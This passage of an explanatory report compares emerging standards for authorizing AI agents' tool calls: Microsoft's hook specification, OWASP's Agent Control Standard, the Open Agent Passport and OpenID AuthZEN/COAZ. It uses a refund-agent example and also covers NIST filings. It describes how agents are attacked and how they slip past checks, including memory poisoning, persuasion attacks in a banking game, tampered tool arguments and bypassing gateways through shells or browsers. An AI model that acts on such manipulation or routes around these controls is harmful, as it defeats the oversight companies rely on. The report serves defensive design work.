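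The policy returns one of five verdicts. `allow` lets the refund through, and `warn` lets it through with a warning. `deny` blocks it. `escalate` sends it to a human, and blocks it if the company has set up no approval system. `transform` replaces part of the target, so the shop could use it to cut a refund to 100 dollars. (The launch post had only the first four verdicts, with redaction as a separate effect.)

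Microsoft promises the same verdict whenever the manifest, snapshot, mode and helper outputs are the same. But a helper output may be a language model's rating, which can vary for the same refund. A company that follows NIST's tenet on deterministic decisions would therefore probably have to keep such ratings out of its allow-or-deny rules.

The specification also defines what happens when a check breaks, which differs a lot between private hooks. Any runtime error inside Microsoft's software produces `deny`, with a reason code that begins `runtime_error:`. Policies may not use that prefix, so an investigator can tell an error from a refusal. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, the reader changes the manifest to look for the tool's name in the wrong place, and the software blocks the call. A common checkpoint would remove these differences between frameworks for any call that reaches it, but if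 the adapter crashes first, the framework's own default still applies.

Failing closed also does not replace a strict policy. The tutorial's policy defaults to `allow` and refuses only recipients at the domain `example.net`. An email to any other outside address would go through, and no error would trigger the safeguard.

Microsoft's main demonstration is an email agent that must not write to people outside the company. One manifest attaches one Rego policy to `pre_tool_call`. A Python program and a JavaScript program running in Node each load the manifest and submit the same call to `send_email` with an outside address, and both get the verdict `deny`. Microsoft also runs a shared set of test cases to confirm that its .NET and Rust versions agree.

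A company can write a rule once and use it from several programming languages, which helps if it has agents in both Python and JavaScript. But both programs load the same compiled core, and the developer typed the same snapshot into each, so it would be surprising if they disagreed. A harder test would give the same email task to a LangChain agent and a CrewAI agent, let each adapter build its own snapshot, and compare the verdicts.

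Microsoft's documentation includes endorsements from IBM, KPMG and several security companies. The most interesting one is from CrewAI, because framework makers would have to support the common format alongside, or instead of, their own hooks. CrewAI's open-source lead, Lorenze Jay, wants guardrails to be declarative, portable and independent of any single vendor, and says the specification is heading that way. His endorsement shows that at least one framework maker sees an advantage in a shared checkpoint, though endorsing the specification takes much less work than supporting it natively.

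### The Agent Control Standard and its guardian agent

The Agent Control Standard is a separate project, despite the similar name. Its two named coordinators, Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury, both work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026.

The Agent Control Standard grew out of the *Agent Observability Standard*, an earlier project hosted by OWASP, a community best known for its lists of common security flaws. The newer standard's introductory file repeats the earlier one almost word for word, including the misspelling "CoycloneDX", but changes the name and adds a few points about control. The newer project uses the MIT licence instead of Apache 2.0. In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, an analyst's report for the Futurum Group, Montenegro (2026) traces the standard to Zenity. In September, OWASP (2026) announced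 that its generative AI security project had received the standard as a donation.

Microsoft's proposal centres on a manifest and the software that evaluates it, while the Agent Control Standard centres on the messages between the runtime and a separate program, the "guardian agent", which evaluates each action. Despite its name, the guardian could be an ordinary rule engine. When the agent reaches a hook, the runtime sends the guardian a message and waits for its decision.

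The documentation of the older standard, OWASP's *Supported hooks*, includes a complete message for a tool call. In that format, the mistaken 5,000-dollar refund would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "steps/toolCallRequest",
  "id": "request-17",
  "params": {
    "toolCallRequest": {
      "executionId": "run-42",
      "toolId": "issue_refund",
      "inputs": [
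        { "name": "order", "value": "8812" },
        { "name": "amount", "value": "5000" },
        { "name": "currency", "value": "USD" }
      ]
    },
    "reasoning": "The lamp arrived broken, so a refund is due.",
    "context": {
      "agent": { "id": "support-1", "name": "Shop support" },
      "user": { "id": "customer-301" },
      "session": { "id": "chat-96" },
      "turnId": "turn-3",
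      "stepId": "step-7",
      "timestamp": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The guardian can answer `allow`, `deny` or `modify`. The runtime calls the tool with the original inputs after `allow` and doesn't call it after `deny`. After `modify`, it uses the new inputs in the reply's `modifiedRequest` field, so the guardian could return the same refund with an amount of 100. In OWASP's example of `modify`, the agent queries a database for every column of a customer table, and the guardian rewrites the query to return only the names and identifiers of 100 customers.

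The message contains more than a gateway normally has, including the user, the session and the agent's stated reason for the call. That reason may be unreliable, because an attacker who has misled the model may also have influenced its explanation. A guardian that compares the refund amount with 100 can ignore the explanation, but one that uses a language model to judge whether the refund makes sense could be misled by it.

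In version 0.1.0, the Agent Control Standard adds two verdicts, `ask` and `defer`, for a total of five, but its set differs from Microsoft's five. Its 16 hooks, like Microsoft's points, cover the start and end of a session, the user's message, tool calls and their results, and the final response. They also cover reading and writing memory, retrieving documents, shortening a long conversation, and starting and stopping sub-agents.

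The extra hooks cover known attacks. Geordie describes research by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 in which hidden text got instructions into an Amazon agent's long-term memory, where they persisted across sessions. A guardian with a hook on memory writes could refuse that text before the agent saved it. But the memory hook isn't one of the six kinds in the standard's mandatory core. A runtime SHOULD provide it where it can observe memory writes. Two runtimes could both conform while only one offers any protection against poisoned memory, so a buyer would have to check which hooks each one supports.

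Under the standard, each session starts with a handshake in which the runtime lists the optional "profiles" it supports. The guardian may refuse the session if its policy needs a profile that isn't listed. This seems a sensible way to let a small coding tool adopt the standard without building everything at once.

One profile, Trace, covers monitoring. A runtime that claims conformance with it must report every supported step in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, or OCSF, a common format for security events, and must also record the guardian's decisions. If the shop's LangChain and Claude Code agents each try to refund 5,000 dollars, both refusals can appear in one security log in the same format. The shop can then audit the decisions as well as the rules in one place, which adds to the case for writing the rules once.

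The core standard also links the steps of a session with a chain of hashes, so that later tampering can be detected. By default, the chain covers only information about each step, not the request's content, so it could show that the agent called a tool at a certain point in the session but not that a refund was for 50 dollars. To prove the amount, the runtime needs the stronger Audit profile, which adds a hash of each request. Microsoft's telemetry also omits tool arguments by default, to protect private data, so an auditor of refunds would need more than the default log in either design.

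Under a profile called Inspect, the runtime starts each session by sending the guardian an "agent bill of materials", a list of the models, tools, MCP servers, memory stores and other components the agent uses. The guardian can refuse the session if the list contains something the company has banned. Another profile requires an update whenever a component changes mid-session. For the shop, this could catch an agent that loads a second, unapproved payment tool, which a rule about `issue_refund` alone would miss.

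*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) compares the standard to OpenTelemetry, which gave software from many vendors one way to report what it is doing. Fogel works at Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the standard. According to Fogel, most coding tools and frameworks already have hooks, and the standard turns them into a common contract while letting each security vendor decide how its own guardian works. Without such a contract, every vendor builds controls that work only inside its own product.

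The two designs would therefore give the shop different kinds of portability. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* aims for controls that are "portable across agent frameworks". A shop that replaced LangChain with CrewAI could keep its guardian and all the rules in it. But if it replaced one vendor's guardian with another's, it might have to rewrite the rules, because the standard doesn't set a common rule language. With Microsoft's manifest, the rules are portable as long as the new framework has an adapter for Microsoft's software.

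Some early evidence suggests that existing hooks are good enough for plain allow and deny decisions to work across frameworks. In June, bar-capsule (2026), a contributor to the project, added three adapters that connect agent frameworks to a guardian through configuration alone. The automated tests for the Claude Code adapter include a live session in which the guardian allows one action and denies another. This is weaker evidence about `ask` and `defer`, where frameworks differ more.

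Montenegro calls the approach "architecturally correct" but says it leaves a problem unsolved. People authorize goals, and the agent works out the actions. If a manager tells the agent to "sort out today's complaints", nobody has specifically authorized a 50-dollar refund on order 8812, so the guardian has no record to check the refund against. The rule the shop wrote in advance about refunds partly solves this. For actions nobody anticipated, the guardian can apply only general rules, and a common format for the question wouldn't supply the missing authorization.

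### The Open Agent Passport

Uchi Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, published in March 2026, covers only the moment before a tool call. It extends the write-once idea by keeping the rules in shared files called policy packs and each agent's limits in that agent's own credential.

The credential, or passport, lists the agent's identity, status, permissions and limits. One of Uchibeke's sample passports allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. A registry signs the passport cryptographically, and the software verifies the signature at every tool call, so an agent can't raise its own limit undetected. The passport's assurance level reflects how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind it. The lowest level relies on the agent's own claim, and the highest ones require government identification or financial records.

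A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action. The library has 21 packs. The one for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and rejects a refund if the amount is over the passport's limit, the currency is unsupported or the reason isn't on the approved list. The shop could use this pack for all its agents, with a limit of 100 dollars for a new agent and 500 for a well-tested one. As published, though, the pack doesn't check who owns the order.

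When an agent proposes a tool call, the software works through these steps in order:

1. If the passport isn't active, deny the call.
2. If the passport doesn't include the capability that the call needs, deny it.
3. Find the policy pack for that capability. If there isn't one, deny the call.
4. If the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum, deny the call.
5. Test each rule in the pack against the call's arguments and the passport's limits. If any rule finds a violation, deny the call.
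6. If the passport requires human approval, escalate the call.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

Each answer produces a signed log entry. With a limit of 100 dollars, the 50-dollar refund passes every step, and the 5,000-dollar refund fails at step 5 with the code `oap.limit_exceeded`. The order of the steps mostly serves to make refusal the default, so a missing passport entry or pack ends in a denial. No step consults a language model, so the same call, passport and pack always get the same answer. Uchibeke's reference software doesn't yet implement step 6, escalation, so companies that need a supervisor's approval have to build that part themselves.

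Uchibeke lists working integrations with five agent platforms, including Claude Code, CrewAI and LangChain. They show how much a common check still depends on the hook each platform provides. The Claude Code integration can return a denial through `PreToolUse`. The LangChain integration uses `on_tool_start`, so the adapter has to raise an error instead, and LangChain could still run the tool unless `raise_error` is on. The integration for Cursor, a coding tool, uses `beforeShellExecution`, which, judging by its name, covers only shell commands.

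Uchibeke supports the design with a direct test, a public game run by APort called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't. By March 2026 the game had produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. The agent uses the same model and interface throughout, but the policy gets stricter from tier to tier.

| | Permissive policy (tier 1) | Restrictive policy (tier 5) |
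|---|---|---|
| What the policy permits | Any recipient, high limits | No capabilities, limit of 0 dollars |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| Decisions by the policy software | 586 (5 denials) | 1,911 (all denials) |

In the first tier, the model was almost the only defence. It declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and the policy software blocked only five more. In the strictest tier, nobody won the $5,000 prize. In several sessions, the model proposed a transfer after players convinced it that the transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the policy software blocked it because the amount or recipient was outside the limits.

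This is good evidence that a strict check outside the model works against people who rely on persuasion, because the players could influence what the model attempted but couldn't change the number in the passport. Uchibeke also cites PCAS, an independent research system that places a similar deterministic check around an agent. It raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across leading models.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, however, because a limit of 0 dollars would block legitimate transfers too. The shop needs a policy that allows a 50-dollar refund and blocks a 5,000-dollar one, and the result for tier 5 doesn't show how well such a policy would withstand attacks. Uchibeke gives success rates only for the two extremes. The players also chose their own tiers and mostly used persuasion instead of technical attacks on the software. Like Microsoft's specification and the Agent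 Control Standard, the passport relies on the runtime to call the check and enforce the result, which the game didn't test.

The median decision took 53 milliseconds on APort's servers, excluding network travel time, and 99% of decisions took no more than 77 milliseconds. A local version took 174 milliseconds, mainly because it started a separate Python process each time. Tools often take between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run, so most companies could probably accept the delay.

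These results don't show whether the check has to be framework-neutral, because the game used only one banking agent. A private hook with the same limits would have refused the same transfers. To test neutrality, Uchibeke would have to give the same passport to agents on several frameworks, attack all of them and compare what got through. Uchibeke acknowledges in the paper being the founder of APort, which sells this approach and ran the test. The company plans to release anonymized data from the game, which would let others check the counts.

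Uchibeke wants standards bodies to recognize "pre-action authorization" as a new category of security control. It would require organizations to write a machine-readable policy, enforce it through a hook before every tool call, give their agents verifiable credentials, keep a tamper-evident log and deny calls by default. The hook requirement comes closest to a common checkpoint, but it doesn't prescribe a message format or a list of verdicts. A framework's private hook would meet the requirement as long as the hook ran before every call and its decisions didn't depend on the model's reasoning.

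## The case for standardising only the authorization question

Uchibeke's proposal would require a check before every tool call but leaves the format of the check's messages open. The AuthZEN working group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect sign-in standard, has instead standardized the question an enforcement point sends to a decision point and the answer it gets back. The group takes no position on where the enforcement point sits, how a developer builds the agent or what language the policy is written in. The foundation's members approved the resulting specification, Authorization API 1.0, by 81 votes to 1 with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*).

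This problem existed before AI agents. Curity, an identity software vendor, explains in *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* that an enforcement point made for Open Policy Agent can't work with a decision point made for XACML, an older access-control standard. For the shop's five frameworks to work with either of two policy engines, developers would have to write ten translations. With a common message, they would need only seven, one for each framework and one for each engine.

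A common message also works outside the agent. Microsoft's interception points exist only inside a runtime, but a shop that follows the Coalition for Secure AI's guidance has to check the refund in the runtime, at the gateway and at the payment service. All three can send the same AuthZEN question to the same decision point. The shop's website can send it too when a human employee issues a refund without an agent.

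*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the foundation, recommends separating authorization decisions from their enforcement for agents. Developers can then concentrate on what their software does while a security team manages the policies in one place. A gateway can also distinguish the user who granted authority from the agent using it, and swap the agent's token for a simple key when an older service accepts nothing else.

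### Four fields and a yes or no

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, divide each question into four parts. The subject is the person or program whose access is in question, the action is what they want to do, the resource is what they want to do it to, and the context describes the circumstances. For the 50-dollar refund, the shop's gateway could send this:

```json
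{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "customer-301" },
  "action": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "properties": { "amount": 50, "currency": "USD" }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "8812" },
  "context": { "agent": "support-1" }
}
```

If the policy permits the refund, the decision point returns `{ "decision": true }`. If not, it returns `{ "decision": false }`, and the gateway must block the refund. Either response can include a context object with reasons or instructions.

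The API specifies the outer fields but very little inside them. The subject and the resource each need a type and an identifier, the action needs a name, and the context is optional. The shop chose the name `issue_refund` and the type `order`, and it chose to put the amount under the action.

The decision point returns a denial as a successful web response containing `false`, but it returns an error code when a login to it fails, so a developer can tell a refused refund from a broken connection. Later versions may add to the API but may not change what is already there, so a hook written for version 1.0 should keep working.

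An enforcement point can also send several questions in one message. If the agent tries to refund the lamp and send a replacement, the gateway can submit both questions together. It can request every answer, or have the decision point stop at the first refusal or the first approval.

Search requests leave part of the question blank. The shop could ask which orders this customer's agent may refund, which users may read a particular account, or which actions a user may take on an order. A runtime could use the last kind of search to offer the model only the tools the policy permits. However, decision points don't have to support searches or batches.

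The working group has also discussed certification. A draft plan, *AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0*, would test whether a decision point accepts well-formed questions and returns correctly structured answers, but not whether the answers are right. A decision point that approved every 5,000-dollar refund could pass. This limit is reasonable for an interface standard, since the right answer depends on each company's policy, but it means the certificate would give buyers evidence of compatibility, not of safety.

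### From a tool call to a question

Somebody still has to turn a tool call into those four fields. The working group's method for doing this is COAZ ("Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN"). *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced two drafts on 31 July. The COAZ Framework covers any protocol, including ordinary web requests, and COAZ-MCP applies it to Model Context Protocol. In both, a mapping made of fixed values and short expressions copies data from the incoming request and the caller's access token into an AuthZEN question.

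Their main example first appeared in February, in Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*. An agent working for a user called Alice calls the tool `get_customer` with two arguments, the customer number `cust-12345` and the case number `case-67890`. The access token it presents identifies Alice in the `sub` field and the agent in the `client_id` field. The gateway uses the mapping in the tool's definition to fill in the question as follows.

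| Part of the question | Expression in the mapping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject type | `'user'` | user |
| Subject identifier | `token.sub` | alice@example.com |
| Action name | none, so the gateway uses the tool's name | get_customer |
| Resource type | `'customer'` | customer |
| Resource identifier | `params.arguments.id` | cust-12345 |
| Agent, in the context | `token.client_id` | the agent's identifier |
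| Case, in the context | `params.arguments.case` | case-67890 |

The gateway sends this question to the decision point. Suppose the company's policy lets employees read a customer's record only while they are working on that customer's case. The decision point looks up case 67890, finds that it concerns this customer and that Alice is handling it, and returns `true`. The gateway then forwards the call to the tool. If a colleague were handling the case, the decision point would return `false`, and the gateway would send an error to the agent without running the tool.

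The February draft also requires the gateway to block the call if it can't reach the decision point or can't fill in the mapping, for instance because an argument is missing. This is stricter than Claude Code's default for a crashed hook.

A policy can trust some values in the table more than others. Alice's identity comes from the token, which the model can't alter once the gateway has verified its signature. The customer number and the case number come from the model, so planted text could change either. Such text could easily get past a policy that only checked whether the message contained any case number. The policy above is safer because it compares the case with both the customer and Alice.

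COAZ-MCP defines a default mapping for each MCP method, so a tool provider doesn't have to write one for every tool. The default is probably enough for a rule such as "this agent may call `issue_refund`". For a rule about the amount or the order, the provider can declare a mapping in the description of the tool's inputs, as `get_customer` does. The gateway reads that description when it fetches the list of tools, and it applies the same mapping whether the call comes from LangChain or CrewAI. A central IT team can therefore control enforcement while the people who wrote the tools explain what the arguments mean.

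In the example, Alice is the subject and the agent is part of the context. A policy can then refuse the request because Alice lacks permission or because the company doesn't trust that agent with customer records. This also helps with the confused deputy attack, because the authorization question includes the person the agent is serving. But there is no settled practice on where to put the agent. *MCP authorization standards* (Olivier, 2026) puts both the agent and its user in the subject, so a policy that checks the context for the agent wouldn't find it.

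The mapping also works only if the token identifies the user. If the shop's agent presents only the shop's credential, `token.sub` identifies the shop, and no expression can recover the customer's identity. Olivier acknowledges that no widely adopted standard reliably carries the user's identity through a whole chain of agents. OAuth Token Exchange, an extension for swapping one token for another, can record that one party is acting for another, but delegation between organizations remains unsolved.

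### Why OAuth scopes may not be enough

MCP already uses OAuth, so a company might ask why it needs a second system. OAuth scopes, the broad permissions in a token, need no extra server and add no delay to each call. South also reports that existing OAuth methods work well when agents stay within one organization's systems and act while the user is present.

Olivier gives three reasons why scopes fall short for tool calls. (Olivier co-founded Cerbos, which sells a decision point that uses AuthZEN.)

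- The token belongs to the agent, so its scopes describe what the agent may do in general and not what it may do for the current user.
- A scope covers a category, such as reading tickets, while the shop needs to know whether this user may read this ticket.
- The authorization server fixes the scopes before the call exists, so they can't take its arguments into account.

The last reason matters most for the shop, because a 50-dollar refund and a 5,000-dollar refund use the same tool, need the same scope, and differ only in their arguments.

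This argument is weaker against OAuth as a whole, because Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to a single refund. Some software still has to decide whether to issue that token, and AuthZEN can help with that decision too. *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how an authorization server could consult a decision point before issuing a token. The decision point could narrow what the server planned to grant but not broaden it.

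The two systems can also work in sequence. Martin Besozzi, whose earlier proposal inspired COAZ, describes the order in *Mastering Secure APIs and AI Agents with Zero Trust*. The MCP server first validates the OAuth token and rejects the call if the token is invalid. It then builds an AuthZEN question from the token and the arguments. The first step is probably enough for a company whose agent only reads public product pages, but a company whose agent moves money also needs the second, unless the payment service already enforces an equivalent rule.

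### Denials that can lead to approval

AuthZEN's two answers, yes and no, seem limited compared with the verdicts that agent frameworks and Microsoft's specification offer. The working group has kept to those two answers and is adding drafts that attach further instructions.

The most developed of these concerns human approval. In its June announcement, the OpenID Foundation (2026) explained that agents often reach a point where the right answer is "not yet", and that companies currently handle this with proprietary connections to their approval systems. McGuinness (2026), in *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile*, defines a common procedure. A 300-dollar refund that needs a supervisor would go through these steps:

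1. The gateway asks whether the agent may issue the refund. The decision point answers `false` but adds an `access_request` object, which shows that approval is possible and when the offer expires.
2. The gateway submits an access request, with proof that it relates to this particular denial.
3. The approval service returns a task handle, a reference the gateway can use to check progress.
4. A supervisor approves the refund in whatever system the shop uses.
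5. The gateway learns of the approval and asks the decision point again. The refund goes through only if the new answer is `true`.

Because the first answer is a denial, a gateway that doesn't support the profile still receives `false` and blocks the refund. It would have no defined way to handle a new verdict called "ask".

When it receives the second question, after the approval, the decision point applies all its rules again, whereas Dapr stops at the first hook's answer. The decision point can therefore still refuse the refund if someone has put a fraud flag on the account in the meantime.

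The task handle survives a restart, so the supervisor can take two days and a different copy of the agent can finish the job. McGuinness also covers approval services that need more information. If the form requires a reason that the customer never gave, the gateway must not invent one. It must ask for the information, pass the request to another component authorized to supply it, or treat the denial as final.

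McGuinness deliberately leaves out the supervisor's inbox, the approval rules and the software that runs the workflow. The shop could replace its gateway without changing the approval system, but changing the approval system might mean rebuilding the supervisor's screen.

The profile also does not solve the problem of supervisors who click "allow" without reading. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a community group's reply to CAISI's January inquiry, warns that approving each action breaks down when agents perform hundreds or thousands of them. It recommends that people decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take and when it must stop. For the shop, that means a limit high enough that the supervisor sees only a few refunds a day.

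Another draft covers obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must carry out if it acts on a decision. For example, a decision might be "yes, but record this refund in the audit log". *Obligations and Advices* (Babeanu, 2026) argued that the two sides have nothing to negotiate, because an enforcement point must refuse the action if it doesn't understand an obligation or can't fulfil it. According to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page, the draft nevertheless lets them establish which obligations both support. This seems useful, because the shop might otherwise discover a mismatch only when its refunds started to fail.

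Microsoft's five verdicts would translate roughly as follows.

| Microsoft's verdict | Nearest AuthZEN answer | Status of the AuthZEN part |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | `true` | Final |
| `deny` | `false` | Final |
| `warn` | `true`, with a warning in the context | Final, but with no agreed format for the warning |
| `escalate` | `false`, with an access request | Draft |
| `transform` | Possibly `true`, with an obligation to change the arguments | Draft |

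The last row is the hardest to do safely with the final API alone. Suppose the decision point approves a 5,000-dollar refund but adds an instruction in the context for the gateway to reduce it to 100. Gazitt and colleagues say that an enforcement point that doesn't understand the context MAY reject the decision, so it may also let the full 5,000 dollars through. Until the obligations draft is final and widely supported, a cautious shop should answer `false` and suggest the smaller amount.

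The objection is partly right. The published standard handles only plain permission and refusal in a way that works between any two products. The working group has credible proposals for the rest, but all are still drafts.

### The Dutch government's version

The Netherlands has adapted AuthZEN for its public sector. Logius, the Dutch government's digital services agency, published the definitive version of Trimpe (2026), *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*, on 25 June. The profile applies to government software in general, not specifically to AI agents.

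The profile keeps the four fields and the yes-or-no decision but adds common names for what goes inside the fields. Suppose a municipality's agent looks up a resident's income to assess a benefit claim. Dutch and EU law requires organizations to keep a record of the purposes for which they process personal data, and the question can include `processing_activity_id`, a link to the relevant entry in that record. If an algorithm in a public register is involved, the question can also include `algorithm_id`. Trace identifiers let an auditor connect the decision to the rest of the request.

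Trimpe also recommends that organizations document what their types and properties mean and include a link to that documentation in each question. Because AuthZEN leaves the contents of its fields loosely defined, two agencies could both use the type "household" and mean different things. The documentation would let a reader check.

The profile is good evidence that a public body can adopt a standard authorization question without choosing a policy engine or an agent framework. It also shows the risk of fragmentation. Trimpe calls it a fork, and it builds on draft 04 of the API instead of the final text. A product that supports AuthZEN will not necessarily produce the identifiers a Dutch agency expects.

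### The work moves to whoever writes the mapping

Critics could say that COAZ hasn't removed the difficult part of the job, only given it to the author of the mapping. The February draft contains an example of how this can go wrong. A tool called `transfer_funds` takes two accounts, an amount and a currency, and its mapping does the following:

- It calls the action a domestic transfer if the currency is US dollars, and an international transfer otherwise.
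- It labels the source account's sensitivity "high" if the amount is over 10,000, and "standard" otherwise.

A payment in dollars to a bank in Singapore would therefore count as domestic. A transfer of 20,000 yen, worth less than 200 dollars, would count as highly sensitive, because the mapping ignores the currency when it tests the amount. The question doesn't include the amount, so a company with a 5,000-dollar limit couldn't enforce that limit. The threshold of 10,000 is a policy decision, but it is in the tool's description, where the company's security team may never look.

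The mapping also misplaces the sensitivity label. It puts the label directly in the resource, but in the API extra details belong under `properties`, and receivers are supposed to ignore fields they don't recognize. A decision point that followed the API strictly would probably ignore the label. Tulshibagwale and Olivier meant the example only as an illustration, and the July drafts have replaced that version. But both are experts, and if they can make this mistake, ordinary tool developers will probably make similar ones.

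The working group argued about how much freedom COAZ should allow. Auto De Medeiros (2026) of Bloomberg pointed out in the mailing list thread *Updated COAZ proposal* that COAZ sets no standard action names or resource types. A server with a `get_file` tool could check whether the user may call that tool, with the file's path as a detail, or whether the user may read the object `bucket/secret.txt`. Auto De Medeiros thought companies would more readily adopt the second form, because most MCP tools provide access to systems that already have permissions for their own files and records.

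Others wanted more agreement first. Babeanu, a co-chair of the group, proposed settling how MCP messages should translate into AuthZEN questions before deciding how tools advertise their mappings. Tulshibagwale (2026) replied that the action name already had a default, and that a policy could use the tool's name alone if it needed no more detail. Besozzi advised against changing MCP's own format, because the MCP community would have to approve the change and its software development kits would have to support it. Tulshibagwale (2026) answered that COAZ did not need that approval. The July binding has a default mapping for every method, which gives Babeanu and Besozzi part of what they wanted.

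The best reply to the objection is that someone has to do this work under either approach. With private hooks, a developer translates the refund separately for each framework. With COAZ, the tool's provider, who knows best what the arguments mean, can do it once. The mapping can also be inspected, unlike similar logic buried in a tool's code. This saves work when several frameworks share one tool. It saves less when a shop uses two payment companies with different mappings, because COAZ does not require both to describe a refund the same way.

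The provider may also be careless or hostile. The February draft recommends that a gateway check whether a mapping is well formed, but a well-formed mapping can still omit the amount. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation group calls for signed tool descriptions so that a gateway can verify who published them. A signature would help against impostors, but the shop would still have to read the mapping to judge whether it was adequate.

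### Calls that no enforcement point sees

A standard authorization question is useful only if an enforcement point sends it. Tulshibagwale and Olivier acknowledge in the February draft that if no enforcement point on a call's path processes the mapping, no AuthZEN check takes place, and the call is subject only to whatever other controls exist. They say that companies SHOULD verify their coverage, not that they MUST.

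An agent can bypass the gateway by calling the payment company from a local function or by running a shell command that does the same. Agents that operate a browser or a desktop can click the refund button, and South warns that such agents bypass all the usual controls on programming interfaces. The OpenID Foundation group adds that agents on employees' own machines inherit the employees' files and logged-in sessions, and that many companies have no tools to monitor these agents.

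The working group can answer that AuthZEN doesn't depend on a gateway. A hook in the runtime can request an authorization decision before a local function runs, and the payment service can do so however the refund request arrives. If an agent clicks the refund button on the shop's website, the website can request a decision too. But the agent is using an employee's session, so the authorization request would identify the employee as the subject and include nothing about the agent. If the employee may refund up to 1,000 dollars, the agent may too. This is one reason the foundation's group considers separate identities for agents its most important recommendation to NIST.

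Gazitt and colleagues acknowledge that even where an enforcement point exists, the decision point has to trust it to supply accurate facts and carry out the decision. If a faulty hook reports a 5,000-dollar refund as 50 dollars, the decision point will approve it.

In its summary, *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), the OpenID Foundation asks NIST for guidance that points companies towards practical standards instead of imposing prescriptive mandates. Its examples are transaction tokens, workload identity and authentication for tool protocols; AuthZEN isn't among them. NIST could follow this advice by recommending AuthZEN as the common form of the authorization question, but each company would still have to make sure that its agents can't act without someone asking that question.

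## The case for setting outcomes and leaving interfaces to frameworks

A regulator could require that result by saying that no agent may refund more than 100 dollars without a supervisor's approval, that each agent may hold only the access its task needs, and that the company must keep a reliable record of what its agents did. The shop could comply by using AuthZEN, Microsoft's specification, a ten-line hook in Strands Agents or a limit at the payment service.

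Many technology companies and trade groups made some version of this case in their replies to CAISI's January request for information.

### What the filers asked NIST to do

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime for agents. They attribute this view to Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, two trade groups (the Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI, and USTelecom) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

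These filers want agent-specific "overlays". An overlay explains what each control in a general catalogue of security controls means for one kind of system. For example, NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, already has a control requiring organizations to enforce approved authorizations for access to their systems. An overlay could add that, for an agent, this includes every tool call that moves money. The control would still describe a result, and auditors who know the catalogue would know where to find it.

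An overlay is compatible with a common interface, because it could recommend AuthZEN as one way to comply. Microsoft filed in favour of overlays in March and published its own hook specification in June. These actions are consistent, since a company can want NIST to state the requirement and also want its own design to become the usual way to meet it.

TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, makes the fullest case for outcomes. It wants NIST to set baseline objectives without prescribing the controls. These objectives would include preventing unauthorized tool calls, ensuring least privilege, keeping agents' actions auditable and making rollback possible. Companies would measure progress by, for instance, how well an agent resists prompt injection and how quickly they detect odd behaviour. Requirements would increase with risk, so an agent that can start a payment would face more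 of them than one that drafts marketing copy.

But TechNet also asks NIST to encourage open, consensus-based standards for identity, authorization and audit when agents interact. It objects to rigid government mandates, so its objection doesn't apply to a voluntary message format.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, likewise wants the government to define safety outcomes rather than dictate how companies build or deploy agents. It speaks well of protocols that let agents from different organizations verify each other. In its example, a scheduling agent shows a travel agency a token that confirms the agent's identity and permission to book.

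In its filing, Anthropic (2026) comes closer to objecting to a common checkpoint. It divides an agent into the model, the tools, the harness that runs the loop, and the environment that sets the outer limits. Anthropic thinks that NIST can evaluate models in a fairly standard way, but that controls in individual products are "harder to standardize from the outside". If NIST works on those controls, Anthropic wants it to have a clear theory of what the standards would add. Yet it also calls open, industry-led standards the fastest route to wide adoption of security practices, and gives its own MCP as an example.

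Other filers put the line in different places:

- The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute want technology-agnostic guidance that doesn't prescribe a single implementation, Cybersecurity Dive reports.
- The Better Identity Coalition wants standards-based ways to tie an agent to the person who authorized it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.
- Beaudet and Rufrano, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, recommend extending protocols such as OAuth and SPIFFE instead of creating parallel ones for AI.
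- BSA (2026), a software trade group, wants to modernize traditional defences without replacing them, and encourages standardization on the main unsolved problems.
- The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) goes the other way and proposes a technical architecture for overseeing agents as they run.

Some filers don't address the question. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* (2026) discusses antitrust law and regulatory sandboxes but not authorization interfaces. This omission should not be counted as opposition, especially since NIST never asked whether frameworks should share an interface. The institute's main request, an antitrust safe harbour for competitors that work together on AI security, might make it easier for framework makers to agree on a shared interface.

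So the filings are good evidence that industry opposes compulsory designs, but weak evidence about voluntary interfaces. Most of these filers build or sell agents, or represent companies that do, so a rule that leaves the design to them would suit them. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it is a reason to assess the arguments rather than just count the filers.

### Performance and design

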